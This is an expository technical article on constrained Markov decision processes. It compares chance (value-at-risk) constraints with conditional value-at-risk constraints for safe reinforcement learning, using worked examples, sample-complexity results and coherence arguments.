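# Chance constraints and conditional value-at-risk constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

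## The decision problem and the two constraints

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an uncertain environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, the environment moves at random to a next state, and the agent collects a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost, which also accumulates over the steps, and a requirement limiting it. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while meeting this requirement. Research on safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error, commonly uses this model. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists robotics, autonomous driving, health care and the fine-tuning of language models among the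 applications.

Because the cost is random, there are several ways to limit it. The usual constraint limits the average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a budget, and a conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The chance and CVaR constraints often agree, but an agent can satisfy one and badly violate the other.

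### The model and the usual constraint

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a typical version of the model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward function, a cost function that is never negative, a distribution over starting states, a maximum number of steps and a budget d. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. One run of the agent from start to finish is an episode, and the episode cost C is the sum of the safety costs over that run:

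C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁

C varies from run to run because the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses all vary. Changing the policy changes the whole distribution of C, not just its average.

Safety-Gymnasium, a public suite of simulated robot tasks, provides an example. In its running tasks, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot moves faster than a set speed and 0 otherwise. In its navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of kinds of violation that occur at that step. Tetteh and Fleming's tasks run for at most 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, so a running robot may exceed the speed limit on up to 25 steps per episode.

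The usual problem is to maximise expected reward subject to E[C] ≤ d. As Wachi and colleagues explain, this form is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. One can multiply the cost by a weight λ, subtract the result from the reward, and solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the combined signal. Many algorithms do this and raise λ whenever the average cost exceeds d.

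A policy can satisfy a constraint on mean cost and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within the budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Adjusting λ does not help, because the adjustment depends only on the gap between the mean and d, so two policies with the same mean lead to the same correction, however different their worst episodes are.

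A limit on the mean bounds the tail only weakly. For a nonnegative cost, Markov's inequality gives P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d. With a mean of 10 and a budget of 25, the bound guarantees only that at most 40% of episodes exceed the budget. To lower that guarantee to 10% using this bound, the designer would have to keep the mean at or below 2.5.

### The chance constraint and value-at-risk

A chance constraint addresses the probability directly. It requires

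P(C > d) ≤ α

where α, the tail level, is a small number such as 0.05. With α = 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the budget.

The same requirement can be written in terms of value-at-risk (VaR), a measure from finance. The VaR of the episode cost C is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most α. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, state that P(C > d) ≤ α holds exactly when VaR ≤ d. If C exceeds d with probability at most α, then d is one of the levels that qualify, so the smallest such level is at most d. Conversely, if VaR ≤ d, then C exceeds d no more often than it exceeds VaR, which happens with probability at most α. "Chance constraint" and "VaR constraint" are therefore two names for the same constraint, and engineers tend to use the first.

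The chance constraint can also be written as a limit on an average. If each episode scores 1 when its total cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise, the mean score is the probability of exceeding the budget. However, this score depends on the whole episode rather than on any single state and action. The agent needs to know how much cost it has already accumulated, so many methods use an augmented state, which combines the ordinary state with the cost so far or the budget left.

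The similarly named "joint chance constraint" in Wachi and colleagues' survey limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode, rather than the probability that it exceeds a cost budget. The two events are the same if each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and the budget is zero.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is the average of C over its worst α fraction of outcomes, and the CVaR constraint requires CVaR ≤ d. Tetteh and Fleming estimate CVaR from 100 episodes with α = 0.1 by averaging the ten highest episode costs. For the policy with ten episodes at 100, this estimate is 100, while the mean cost is 10.

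When C has a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the expected cost given that the cost is at or above VaR. Many papers introduce CVaR this way, and its name comes from this conditional expectation. The equality does not hold in general when C equals VaR with positive probability, that is, when the distribution has an atom at the quantile. This happens often in safe reinforcement learning. When the cost counts unsafe steps, C is a whole number, and a decent policy may have zero cost in a large share of its episodes.

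Suppose a policy's cost C is 30 with probability 0.08 and 0 otherwise, and let α be 0.1. Only 8% of episodes have a cost above 0, so VaR is 0. The expected cost given C ≥ 0 is the overall mean, 2.4, and the expected cost given C > 0 is 30. Neither is the average over the worst 10% of episodes, because the first averages over all episodes and the second over only 8% of them.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolve this by splitting the atom. They take all the outcomes above VaR and then just enough of the probability at VaR to bring the total up to α. In the example that means the whole 0.08 at cost 30 and 0.02 from the mass at zero:

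CVaR = (0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.1 = 24

The same rule can split a single scenario. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an example with six equally likely losses and a tail probability of 5/12. The two largest losses account for 4/12, so half of the third-largest is also included, and the three losses receive weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

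Another definition needs no talk of atoms at all, and most algorithms rely on it:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α }

Here ν is a trial threshold, and (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(C > ν)/α, since only episodes with costs above ν contribute any excess. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes have costs above ν. It stops falling at the first level that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, which is VaR. The minimisation thus gives VaR as the threshold and CVaR as the value of the expression there.

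Rockafellar and Uryasev first published the formula for continuous distributions only, then proved it for any distribution with a finite mean. They also showed that the best threshold need not be unique. For the policy with a 10% chance of costing 100, every threshold from 0 to 100 gives the same value at α = 0.1. For example, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 10/0.1 = 100, and a threshold of 60 gives 60 + 4/0.1 = 100. VaR is the lowest of these thresholds, 0.

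The formula is especially convenient inside a constraint because CVaR, as a minimum over ν, is at most d whenever some ν brings the expression to d or below. One can therefore search over policies and thresholds ν together, without first computing each policy's quantile. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) do this in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, optimising ν alongside the policy parameters.

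### Four policies compared

Let the budget be d = 25 and the tail level α = 0.1 (larger than one would usually want, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). Each of the four policies below has one possible bad cost and otherwise costs nothing.

| Policy | Bad cost and its probability | Mean | P(C > 25) | VaR | CVaR | Chance constraint | CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, with 0.08 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 24 | met | met |
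| 2 | 40, with 0.08 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 32 | met | not met |
| 3 | 1,000, with 0.08 | 80 | 0.08 | 0 | 800 | met | not met |
| 4 | 26, with 0.12 | 3.12 | 0.12 | 26 | 26 | not met | not met |

Policy 1 goes over budget in 8% of its episodes and still meets the CVaR constraint, because CVaR ≤ d limits the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, not the cost of each one. Some of those episodes have zero cost, which brings the average down to 24.

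Policies 2 and 3 have the same probability of exceeding the budget and the same VaR, so either both satisfy the chance constraint or neither does, although a bad episode under policy 3 costs 25 times as much. Sarykalin and colleagues note that, in general, the largest loss beyond VaR can increase greatly without changing VaR. Policy 3's mean cost of 80 also exceeds the ordinary limit on expected cost, which shows that a chance constraint does not imply a limit on the mean. A CVaR constraint does imply one, because the average of the worst outcomes can never be below the average of all outcomes.

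Policy 4 narrowly violates both constraints. It exceeds the budget by only one unit, but it does so in 12% of episodes, so the chance constraint excludes it while admitting policy 3. This ranking is right if any overrun means a crash, but hard to defend if cost measures damage.

Any policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint at the same d and α, so no row of the table shows a policy that meets only the CVaR constraint. The feasible set of the CVaR constraint (all the policies that satisfy it) therefore lies inside the feasible set of the chance constraint. This makes CVaR a conservative approximation of the chance constraint, or what Tangri and Calliess call a "safe approximation".

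The choice of α also affects the two measures differently. Under policy 3, VaR is 0 when α is at least 0.08 and jumps to 1,000 below that. CVaR rises gradually as α falls, from 800 at α = 0.1 to about 889 at 0.09 and 1,000 at 0.08. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR always varies continuously with α. If a designer is unsure whether to specify 0.07 or 0.09, the choice matters less under a CVaR constraint, at least for the measured risk of a given policy.

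### Notation in the literature

From here on, C is the undiscounted episode cost, d is the budget and α is the small tail probability in both constraints. These conventions vary a lot between papers, especially the meaning of α.

Tetteh and Fleming use α for the tail probability, as does *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026). Rockafellar and Uryasev, and Sarykalin and colleagues, use it for the confidence level, so for a 5% tail their α is 0.95, and their formula divides by 1 − α. Someone who puts 0.05 into a formula that expects a confidence level gets the average of the worst 95% of outcomes, which is close to the plain mean. For policy 3, that average is about 84, while the average of the worst 5% is 1,000.

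Chow and colleagues' definitions need especially careful reading because α and β change meaning between the two constraints. In the CVaR constraint, α is the confidence level and β is the budget, while in the chance constraint, α is the budget and β is the permitted probability. They describe CVaR in the text as the average of the worst α fraction of losses, but their formula averages the worst 1 − α fraction. Their chance constraint also counts an episode that lands exactly on the threshold as a violation, which matters when costs are whole numbers.

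Other papers do not use α. Tangri and Calliess write ε for the tail and ℓ for the budget, and *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) uses β for the tail. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses p for the level, and its bad outcomes are the low ones because the random quantity is a payoff. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) lists average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and expected tail loss as other names for CVaR. Discounting also differs between papers. Tangri and Calliess discount later costs, while Chow and colleagues do so for CVaR but not for the chance constraint, reasoning that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

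### Three views of what to constrain

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which constraint to impose. Some think safety means staying within the budget, so the designer should bound the probability of exceeding it, regardless of the size of the overrun. Others think the harm comes from the size of the overrun, so the designer should bound the average cost of the worst outcomes for its own sake. A third group wants to bound the probability but imposes the CVaR constraint to do so, because it is stricter and, in many optimisation problems, easier to compute with.

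## The case for bounding the probability of exceeding the budget

In many systems, failure either happens or does not. A robot hits a person or misses them, and a delivery drone gets back to base or runs out of charge on the way. An investor who trades with borrowed money faces a margin call, a demand for more collateral, once the account falls below a level fixed in the contract. When the budget d marks a point like this, it is natural to require that the agent rarely cross it, and P(C > d) ≤ α is that requirement. On this view, it should not be replaced with a different requirement because it is hard to compute.

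The usual constraint on mean cost is a poor substitute for a bound on the probability of exceeding the budget. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) argue that it can permit a violation in every run, as long as the violations stay small enough in total.

A bound on the probability is also easy to state and audit. A rule that at most one trip in twenty may end with an empty battery is easy to understand, and an inspector can check it by counting trips, without recording how bad each failure was or knowing how bad a failure could be.

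The most distinctive argument for a chance constraint is that it needs no scale of severity. Suppose one engineer records a robot's episode cost as the speed at which it hits an obstacle, and another records the energy of the impact, which grows with the square of the speed. Both find the same violation probability, because C exceeds d exactly when g(C) exceeds g(d) for any strictly increasing function g. With CVaR they can disagree. The policy from the earlier table that costs 30 with probability 0.08 has a CVaR of 24 at α = 0.1, which is within a budget of 25. After squaring, the bad cost is 900 and the budget is 625, but CVaR is 0.08 × 900 / 0.1 = 720, so the same policy fails. Changing units, say from metres to feet, does not cause this problem, because CVaR and the budget change in proportion. A nonlinear change of scale can cause it, and for injuries or damaged equipment there is often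 no agreement about which scale is right.

This invariance applies to the total cost of an episode. When an episode has many steps, squaring each step's cost before adding the costs together can change which episodes go over budget. The designer therefore still needs a scale for adding costs within an episode, though not for comparing overruns between episodes.

The argument is strongest when physics, a contract or a law sets the threshold d, and weaker when d is only a round number. In the running tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, for example, the budget is 25 steps above the speed limit, and it is hard to see why an episode with 26 such steps should count as a failure when one with 25 does not.

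### Tracking the remaining budget

The direct method uses the augmented state described earlier. The policy chooses its action based on the state s, the remaining budget b and the step h, so it can take a risk while most of the budget is left and avoid the same risk once the budget is spent.

Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the episode ends over budget, starting from that situation. At the end of the episode, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Before the end, if the policy picks action a at a cost of c(s, a), then

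q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. One starts at the last step and works backwards. This is the ordinary recursion for expected reward, applied to a reward of 1 for every episode that ends over budget.

Suppose an agent has three steps and a budget of 1. At each step it can play safe, which earns nothing and costs nothing, or take a risky action, which earns 1 and has a 0.2 probability of costing 1. The agent goes over budget if it incurs two or more costs. The table compares an agent that always takes the risky action with a careful agent that does the same, except that it plays safe on the last step if it has incurred exactly one cost.

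| Steps left | Always risky, budget 1 left | Always risky, budget 0 left | Careful, budget 1 left | Careful, budget 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.104 | – | 0.04 | – |

We calculate each entry from the row above it. With two steps and no budget left, the always-risky agent goes over immediately with probability 0.2. Otherwise, it goes over on the last step with the probability of 0.2 from the row above, so the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With three steps left and room in the budget for one cost, its violation probability is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.104. The careful agent goes over budget only if its first two actions both incur a cost, which has probability 0.04. Of these two policies, only the careful one is acceptable at α = 0.05.

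The careful agent gives up little reward for this. It plays safe on the last step with probability 0.32, so it earns 2.68 on average instead of 3. An agent that could not see its accumulated cost would have to fix one safe step in advance to reach the same 0.04, and would earn only 2. (After two costs the careful agent takes the risky action again, because the constraint is blind to how far over budget an episode goes.)

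### Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

The recursion needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent has to estimate. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show how many samples this takes. They study infinite-horizon MDPs with finitely many states and actions and discounted costs, where a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1.

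Their first step is to make the problem finite without classifying any unsafe policy as safe. They choose a horizon late enough that the total discounted cost after it is at most a small allowance, and subtract this allowance from the budget at the start. They then measure the budget in small units, rounding the starting budget down and each step's cost up. Any episode that stays within the rounded budget is therefore also within the true budget d. The only possible error is to fail an episode whose cost is just below d.

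To learn the transition probabilities, Lu and Yi assume a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. The learner draws n next states for each state-action pair and forms a confidence set containing every distribution over next states that is reasonably compatible with the sample. Some of these distributions give positive probability to next states that never appeared in the sample, which is important when the dangerous outcome is rare. At each step, the pessimistic version of the recursion replaces the unknown probabilities with the distribution in the confidence set that makes the violation probability largest. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is never below the true violation probability.

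This bound holds for all policies at once, which accounts for most of the saving in samples. Ten states and two actions already give 1,024 deterministic policies, and letting policies depend on the budget and the time multiplies that number. A learner that tested each policy separately and picked the best-looking one could easily pick one that was merely lucky in the data. Lu and Yi put their confidence sets around the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy, so the guarantee still covers a policy chosen after seeing the data.

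The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose pessimistic violation probability is below α by a set margin. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples it needs is

|S| |A| × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ) ρ²) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the price of finding a good policy. Here ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Ordinary Markov decision processes with no constraint at all have the same term. The second term is the price of certifying safety. The margin ρ is the gap between α and the violation probability of the policy that serves as the standard of comparison, so halving ρ quadruples this term.

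The certification term grows more slowly with the horizon because an error in the probabilities of whole trajectories changes a violation probability by at most that error, but can change the total reward by up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much. The two terms are equal when ρ = (1 − γ)ε, which is a margin of 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5. For any wider margin, certifying safety takes fewer samples than finding a good policy. The best earlier bound, which Lu and Yi helped to derive, grew with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

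Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so no algorithm can avoid either term in the worst case. For the certification term, they construct problems in which every decision state has one safe action, and the other actions are slightly more likely to lead to failure. A policy can satisfy the constraint only if it picks the safe action in nearly all of these states. The difference in failure probability per step is proportional to (1 − γ)ρ, and telling the actions apart takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples for each action.

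These results require that each state and action lead to only a few possible next states and that the learner know a limit on their number, which rules out a robot subject to continuous noise. The learner is also compared with the best policy that passes the rounded test with margin ρ, rather than the best one that satisfies the original constraint. A policy whose cost often lands just below the budget can be perfectly safe and still fail that test, even when the transition probabilities are known.

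The most serious condition is that planning needs a solver that finds the best certified policy. Lu and Yi assume such a solver, but they show that the exact problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. The agent passes through one state per item and chooses whether to take that item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the weight limit is the budget.

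A coarse budget grid would make that problem easy, but a similar one would remain hard. Suppose each episode starts in one of many states, and the agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action's reward and chance of failure differ from state to state. A deterministic policy must select the states in which to take the risky action while keeping the overall failure probability at or below α. This is again a knapsack problem, with α as the weight limit. So the sample bound refutes the claim that chance constraints are inherently hard to learn, but does little to refute the claim that they are hard to optimise.

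Lu and Yi's second algorithm is for policies that may randomise. It improves a policy gradually from simulated episodes, without estimating the transition probabilities. It guarantees only a policy close to a point where small changes no longer help, which could be far from the best one. The last step is an audit of the policy on fresh episodes. With one constraint and ρ = 0.02, the audit needs about 18,450 episodes to be 95% sure of the result, regardless of how large the costs can be. If α = 0.05, the policy passes when at most 4% of these episodes go over budget; otherwise, the algorithm returns no policy.

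Lu and Yi tested the first algorithm on a simulated power network with 14 nodes and one battery. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle, and the cost measures how badly transmission lines are overloaded. They allowed a violation probability of 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in its class every time. The baseline instead limited the mean cost tightly enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the same 0.15, and it returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With unlimited data, the baseline's reward would be only about 0.2% lower (4.455 against 4.464), so the main advantage of the direct constraint in this test was that it needed far fewer samples. The comparison did not include CVaR.

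### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In the three-step example with α = 0.05, the careful policy exceeds the budget with probability 0.04, and no deterministic policy can use the remaining 0.01 to earn more reward. A randomized policy can. If the careful agent reaches the last step with no budget left and then takes the risky action with probability 5/32 and the safe action otherwise, its violation probability rises to exactly 0.05 and its expected reward rises from 2.68 to 2.73, the maximum for any policy under this constraint.

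Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result of this type. They require that from any safe state the agent should remain safe over the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. Under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy tosses a biased coin in each state to choose between at most two actions, with the actions and the bias depending on the state. If each available action is plotted as a point, with its risk on one axis and its expected reward on the other, randomising among actions can reach any point between them. The best reward for a given risk lies on the edge of the resulting shape, and every point on a straight edge is a mixture of its two ends, so two actions are enough. If α = 0, the agent cannot accept more risk in return for more reward, and a deterministic policy is enough.

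Randomising can increase the reward substantially. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, a point has to reach a goal on the far side of some dangerous regions, with a violation probability of at most 17%. The direct route between the regions exceeds that limit, so the deterministic policy always goes around and earns an average reward of 0.87. The randomised policy earns 1.83 under the same limit by sometimes taking the direct route and offsetting the added risk with a wider detour the rest of the time. The advantage disappears when the limit reaches about 22%, because the deterministic policy can then take the direct route too. Most safety requirements would allow much less risk than this, and the example does not show how much randomising gains at 1% or 5%.

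Training such a policy does not follow the theorem exactly. Shen and colleagues train several policies with different limits and mix the best two with a fixed probability, rather than one that depends on the state. On a robot navigation benchmark, this raised the reward only where reward grew at an increasing rate as the limit was relaxed, and the constraint there was on expected cost. Their procedure also chooses randomly between the two policies at every step, although the averages it relies on hold for a policy drawn once per episode.

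Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, reach a different conclusion. Their algorithm penalises violations, raising the penalty when the violation probability is too high and lowering it when the probability is below the limit. They claim that this leads to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible once the state includes the relevant history. But their proof assumes that the violation probability converges when the penalty does, and in the three-step example it would not. At a penalty of 5 per violation, the always-risky policy and the careful policy are equally good. Just below that penalty the algorithm picks the always-risky policy, with a violation probability of 0.104, and just above it the careful policy, with 0.04, so it would keep switching between them. The always-risky policy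 violates the constraint, and the careful policy earns only 2.68, less than the 2.73 that randomising achieves. A designer who insists on a deterministic policy should therefore expect to lose some reward.

### A budget for the episode or safety at every step

A budget on the total cost allows some unsafe steps. Many engineers instead require the whole trajectory to be safe with probability at least 1 − α. This joint chance constraint, mentioned earlier, amounts to a budget of zero unsafe steps, so the same recursion solves it. The remaining budget now has only two values, safe so far or already failed. Cordiano and colleagues track this with one binary flag and add a second that equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. Since an episode has at most one first unsafe step, the expected sum of the second flag equals the probability of failure, even for episodes that never end.

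Limiting the risk of each step separately is a much weaker requirement. If every step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 87% of episodes with 200 steps contain at least one unsafe step. Shen and colleagues use a constraint of intermediate strength, which limits the risk over the next T steps from every safe state to α. With T = 10 and α = 0.05, a policy that had the maximum 5% chance of failing in each successive block of ten steps would fail in about 64% of 200-step episodes.

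By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the probabilities of being unsafe at each step add up to at most α over the episode, the whole trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This sum is an expected cost, which standard algorithms can handle, but constraining it can be very strict because unsafe steps tend to come in runs. Suppose a robot leaves the safe region in 4% of episodes and stays outside for ten steps each time. Its failure probability is 0.04, but the sum is 0.4. To bring the sum down to 0.05, the robot would have to leave the region in only 0.5% of episodes.

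Chen and Paternain propose a family of constraints ranging from the sum over steps to the exact requirement. They divide the trajectory into overlapping windows of N + 1 consecutive steps and count the windows in which every step is safe. With N = 0 each window is a single step, and with N at its maximum the only window is the whole trajectory. They prove that for any N, the trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − α if the expected number of windows containing an unsafe step is at most α.

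They present a longer window as a closer approximation to the exact requirement, but this need not be true for windows of intermediate length. An isolated unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes one window unsafe when N = 0 and six overlapping windows unsafe when N = 5, so the longer window is stricter under their theorem. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it adjusts the weight on safety according to whether whole trajectories were safe, and uses the windows only to decide which steps to reward.

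Chen and Paternain tested N = 5 on six simulated robot tasks with 200 steps and a target of 95% safe trajectories. This setting collected more reward than the exact constraint in all six tasks and more than the sum over steps in five, but it missed the safety target in every task, with only 80% to 88% of trajectories safe. The exact constraint is easy to state and audit, but it was hard to train for in these tests. It reached the target in two tasks, where it collected less than half as much reward as N = 5, and in the other four only 61% to 87% of its trajectories were safe. Chen and Paternain attribute this to noise in its sampled gradients.

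### Several constraints at once

The standard objection to tracking the budget is that the table of violation probabilities becomes too large. With 100 budget levels for each of three constraints, the table has a million entries for every state and time step. Lu and Yi's guarantee requires a much finer grid. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and a budget of 1, their settings give about 12,800 levels and a horizon of 1,407 steps, or 18 million entries for each state of the environment. A second constraint of the same kind would raise this to about 230 billion.

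Finer grids do not require more data, because the agent already knows that each action's cost is subtracted from the remaining budget and only has to learn how the environment's state changes. Lu and Yi find that the number of budget levels affects planning time but not their sample bound. The objection is correct for planning, though how much it matters depends on the costs. When the cost counts unsafe steps and the budget is 25, there are only 27 levels, including failure, and no rounding is necessary. When every step must be safe, each constraint needs just one flag, and a single flag is enough for all the constraints if the designer wants them to hold jointly.

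For costs that vary continuously, a neural network that takes the accumulated cost as an additional input can replace the table. Jiang, Mai and colleagues do this in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* with two standard deep learning algorithms, DQN and SAC. Their method penalises only the episodes that go over budget, whereas the usual method penalises cost in every episode. If the penalty is a fixed amount, applied once when an episode first exceeds the budget, its expected value is proportional to the violation probability. The paper uses the same additional input to limit the expected excess over the budget, a constraint closely related to CVaR, so chance constraints are not the only ones that require tracking the cost so far. Each further constraint adds one input to the network instead of multiplying the size of a table. However, the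 violation probability is no longer computed exactly, and a policy trained this way still needs to be tested on fresh episodes before anyone relies on it.

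## The case for bounding the average of the worst outcomes

A delivery robot that scrapes a parked car and one that runs into a cyclist may both have exceeded their damage budget, but the second failure is worse. People who want a CVaR constraint for its own sake argue from cases like this that a safety requirement should become harder to meet as the bad outcomes get worse, which doesn't happen with a chance constraint.

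*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme example. A cautious controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A reckless controller has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the cautious controller and 1.99 for the reckless one. A robot that minimises VaR therefore picks the reckless controller, which lowers VaR by 0.01 but has a one-in-five chance of a cost of 10 billion. CVaR is about 2.7 for the cautious controller and 6.7 billion for the reckless one, so a robot that minimises CVaR picks the cautious controller.

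The example depends on a large tail level. At α = 0.1, a VaR constraint would also rule out the reckless controller, because the disaster has probability 0.2. But lowering α doesn't remove the problem, since a disaster with probability just below the new α would again have no effect on VaR.

Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to them when costs vary over a range. Chow and colleagues likewise find VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state. So the two camps partly disagree about which situation is typical.

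### Adding up risks

The best-known theoretical argument for CVaR comes from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties with an imaginary Robot Certification Agency, where a robot's measured risk is the amount of money its owner must deposit to cover its possible costs.

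Monotonicity means that if one robot costs no more than another whatever happens, its deposit should be no larger. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed cost of 10 raises the deposit by exactly 10. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so changing the currency makes no difference. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because both are unlikely to fail at once.

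VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose two robots fail independently, each with probability 0.04, and each costs 100 if it fails and nothing otherwise. Let α be 0.05.

| | One robot | Sum of two separate deposits | Both robots together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any cost | 0.04 | – | 0.0784 |
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Each robot fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, so its VaR is 0. At least one of the two fails with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the total is 100. An agency that used VaR would ask for nothing from two owners with one robot each and for 100 from one owner with both. The CVaR of the total averages the 0.16% of episodes in which both robots fail with enough of the single failures to make up 5%:

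CVaR = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 160, so an owner gains nothing by registering the robots separately.

Subadditivity also lets a designer divide a total budget among several robots, or among the stages of one episode, and check each part alone. If each part's CVaR is within its share, the CVaR of the total is within the whole budget, however the parts depend on each other. This does not work with a chance constraint. If each of the two robots above has a budget of 25, each passes at α = 0.05, but together they exceed 50 in 7.84% of episodes. To guarantee 5% for the pair without knowing how their failures are related, the designer would have to allow each robot only a 2.5% chance of exceeding its budget, or 0.05% each with 100 robots.

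A good reply to this is that two robots are riskier than one if what matters is whether anything goes wrong at all, so VaR should go up. The reply is stronger when the robots share a fault and always fail together. The pair then costs 200 with probability 0.04, and its VaR returns to 0. This is an improvement for someone who counts bad days, since there are about half as many, but it is worse for someone who counts damage, and CVaR rises from 103.2 to 160. The coherence argument therefore persuades only those who already think that harms should be added together.

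Majumdar and Pavone add two more properties to the four. If two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit should equal the sum of the separate deposits, as it does with the shared fault. Two robots with the same distribution of costs should also need the same deposit. CVaR has all six properties. Variance is the other obvious way to account for severity, but a robot that minimises the mean plus the variance can choose a controller that is never better than the alternative. For example, across four equally likely outcomes, one controller might cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, because its costs are more spread out.

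The plain mean and the worst case also have all six properties. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem from the finance literature that every measure with these properties is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The mean is CVaR at α = 1, and the worst case is its limit as α goes to 0. Majumdar and Pavone suggest choosing among these measures by learning how people weigh risks in the application at hand. The six properties therefore give a reason to reject VaR, but averaging over the worst 5% in particular needs a separate justification.

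Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. They expect that robots may one day face similar rules.

### After the budget is spent

The constraints differ most visibly in what an agent does after it exceeds its cost budget. Under policy 1 from the opening comparison, an accident with cost 30 happens with probability 0.08, and we again use d = 25 and α = 0.1. If the accident happens early in the episode, the agent can then either finish carefully or rush. Rushing earns extra reward but adds 100 to the cost.

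The chance constraint allows the agent to rush after every accident. These episodes are already over budget, so the violation probability stays at 0.08. If rushing earns any extra reward, the best policy always rushes after an accident. The agent in the three-step example did the same thing on a smaller scale when it resumed the risky action after two costs.

Under the CVaR constraint, let q be the probability of rushing after an accident. The average cost of an accident episode is then 30 + 100q, and

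CVaR = 0.08 × (30 + 100q) / 0.1 = 24 + 80q

This must not exceed 25, so q can be at most 0.0125. The agent may rush after one accident in 80, which is one episode in 1,000 overall. An agent that always rushed would have a CVaR of 104.

Under CVaR, rushing also has the same effect whether or not there has been an accident. An agent that rushed only in episodes without an accident could again do so in one episode in 1,000, because 100 extra units of cost in the tail raise the average by the same amount either way. Under the chance constraint, rushing uses up part of the allowance only if there has been no accident, so the constraint gives the agent no incentive to be careful after one.

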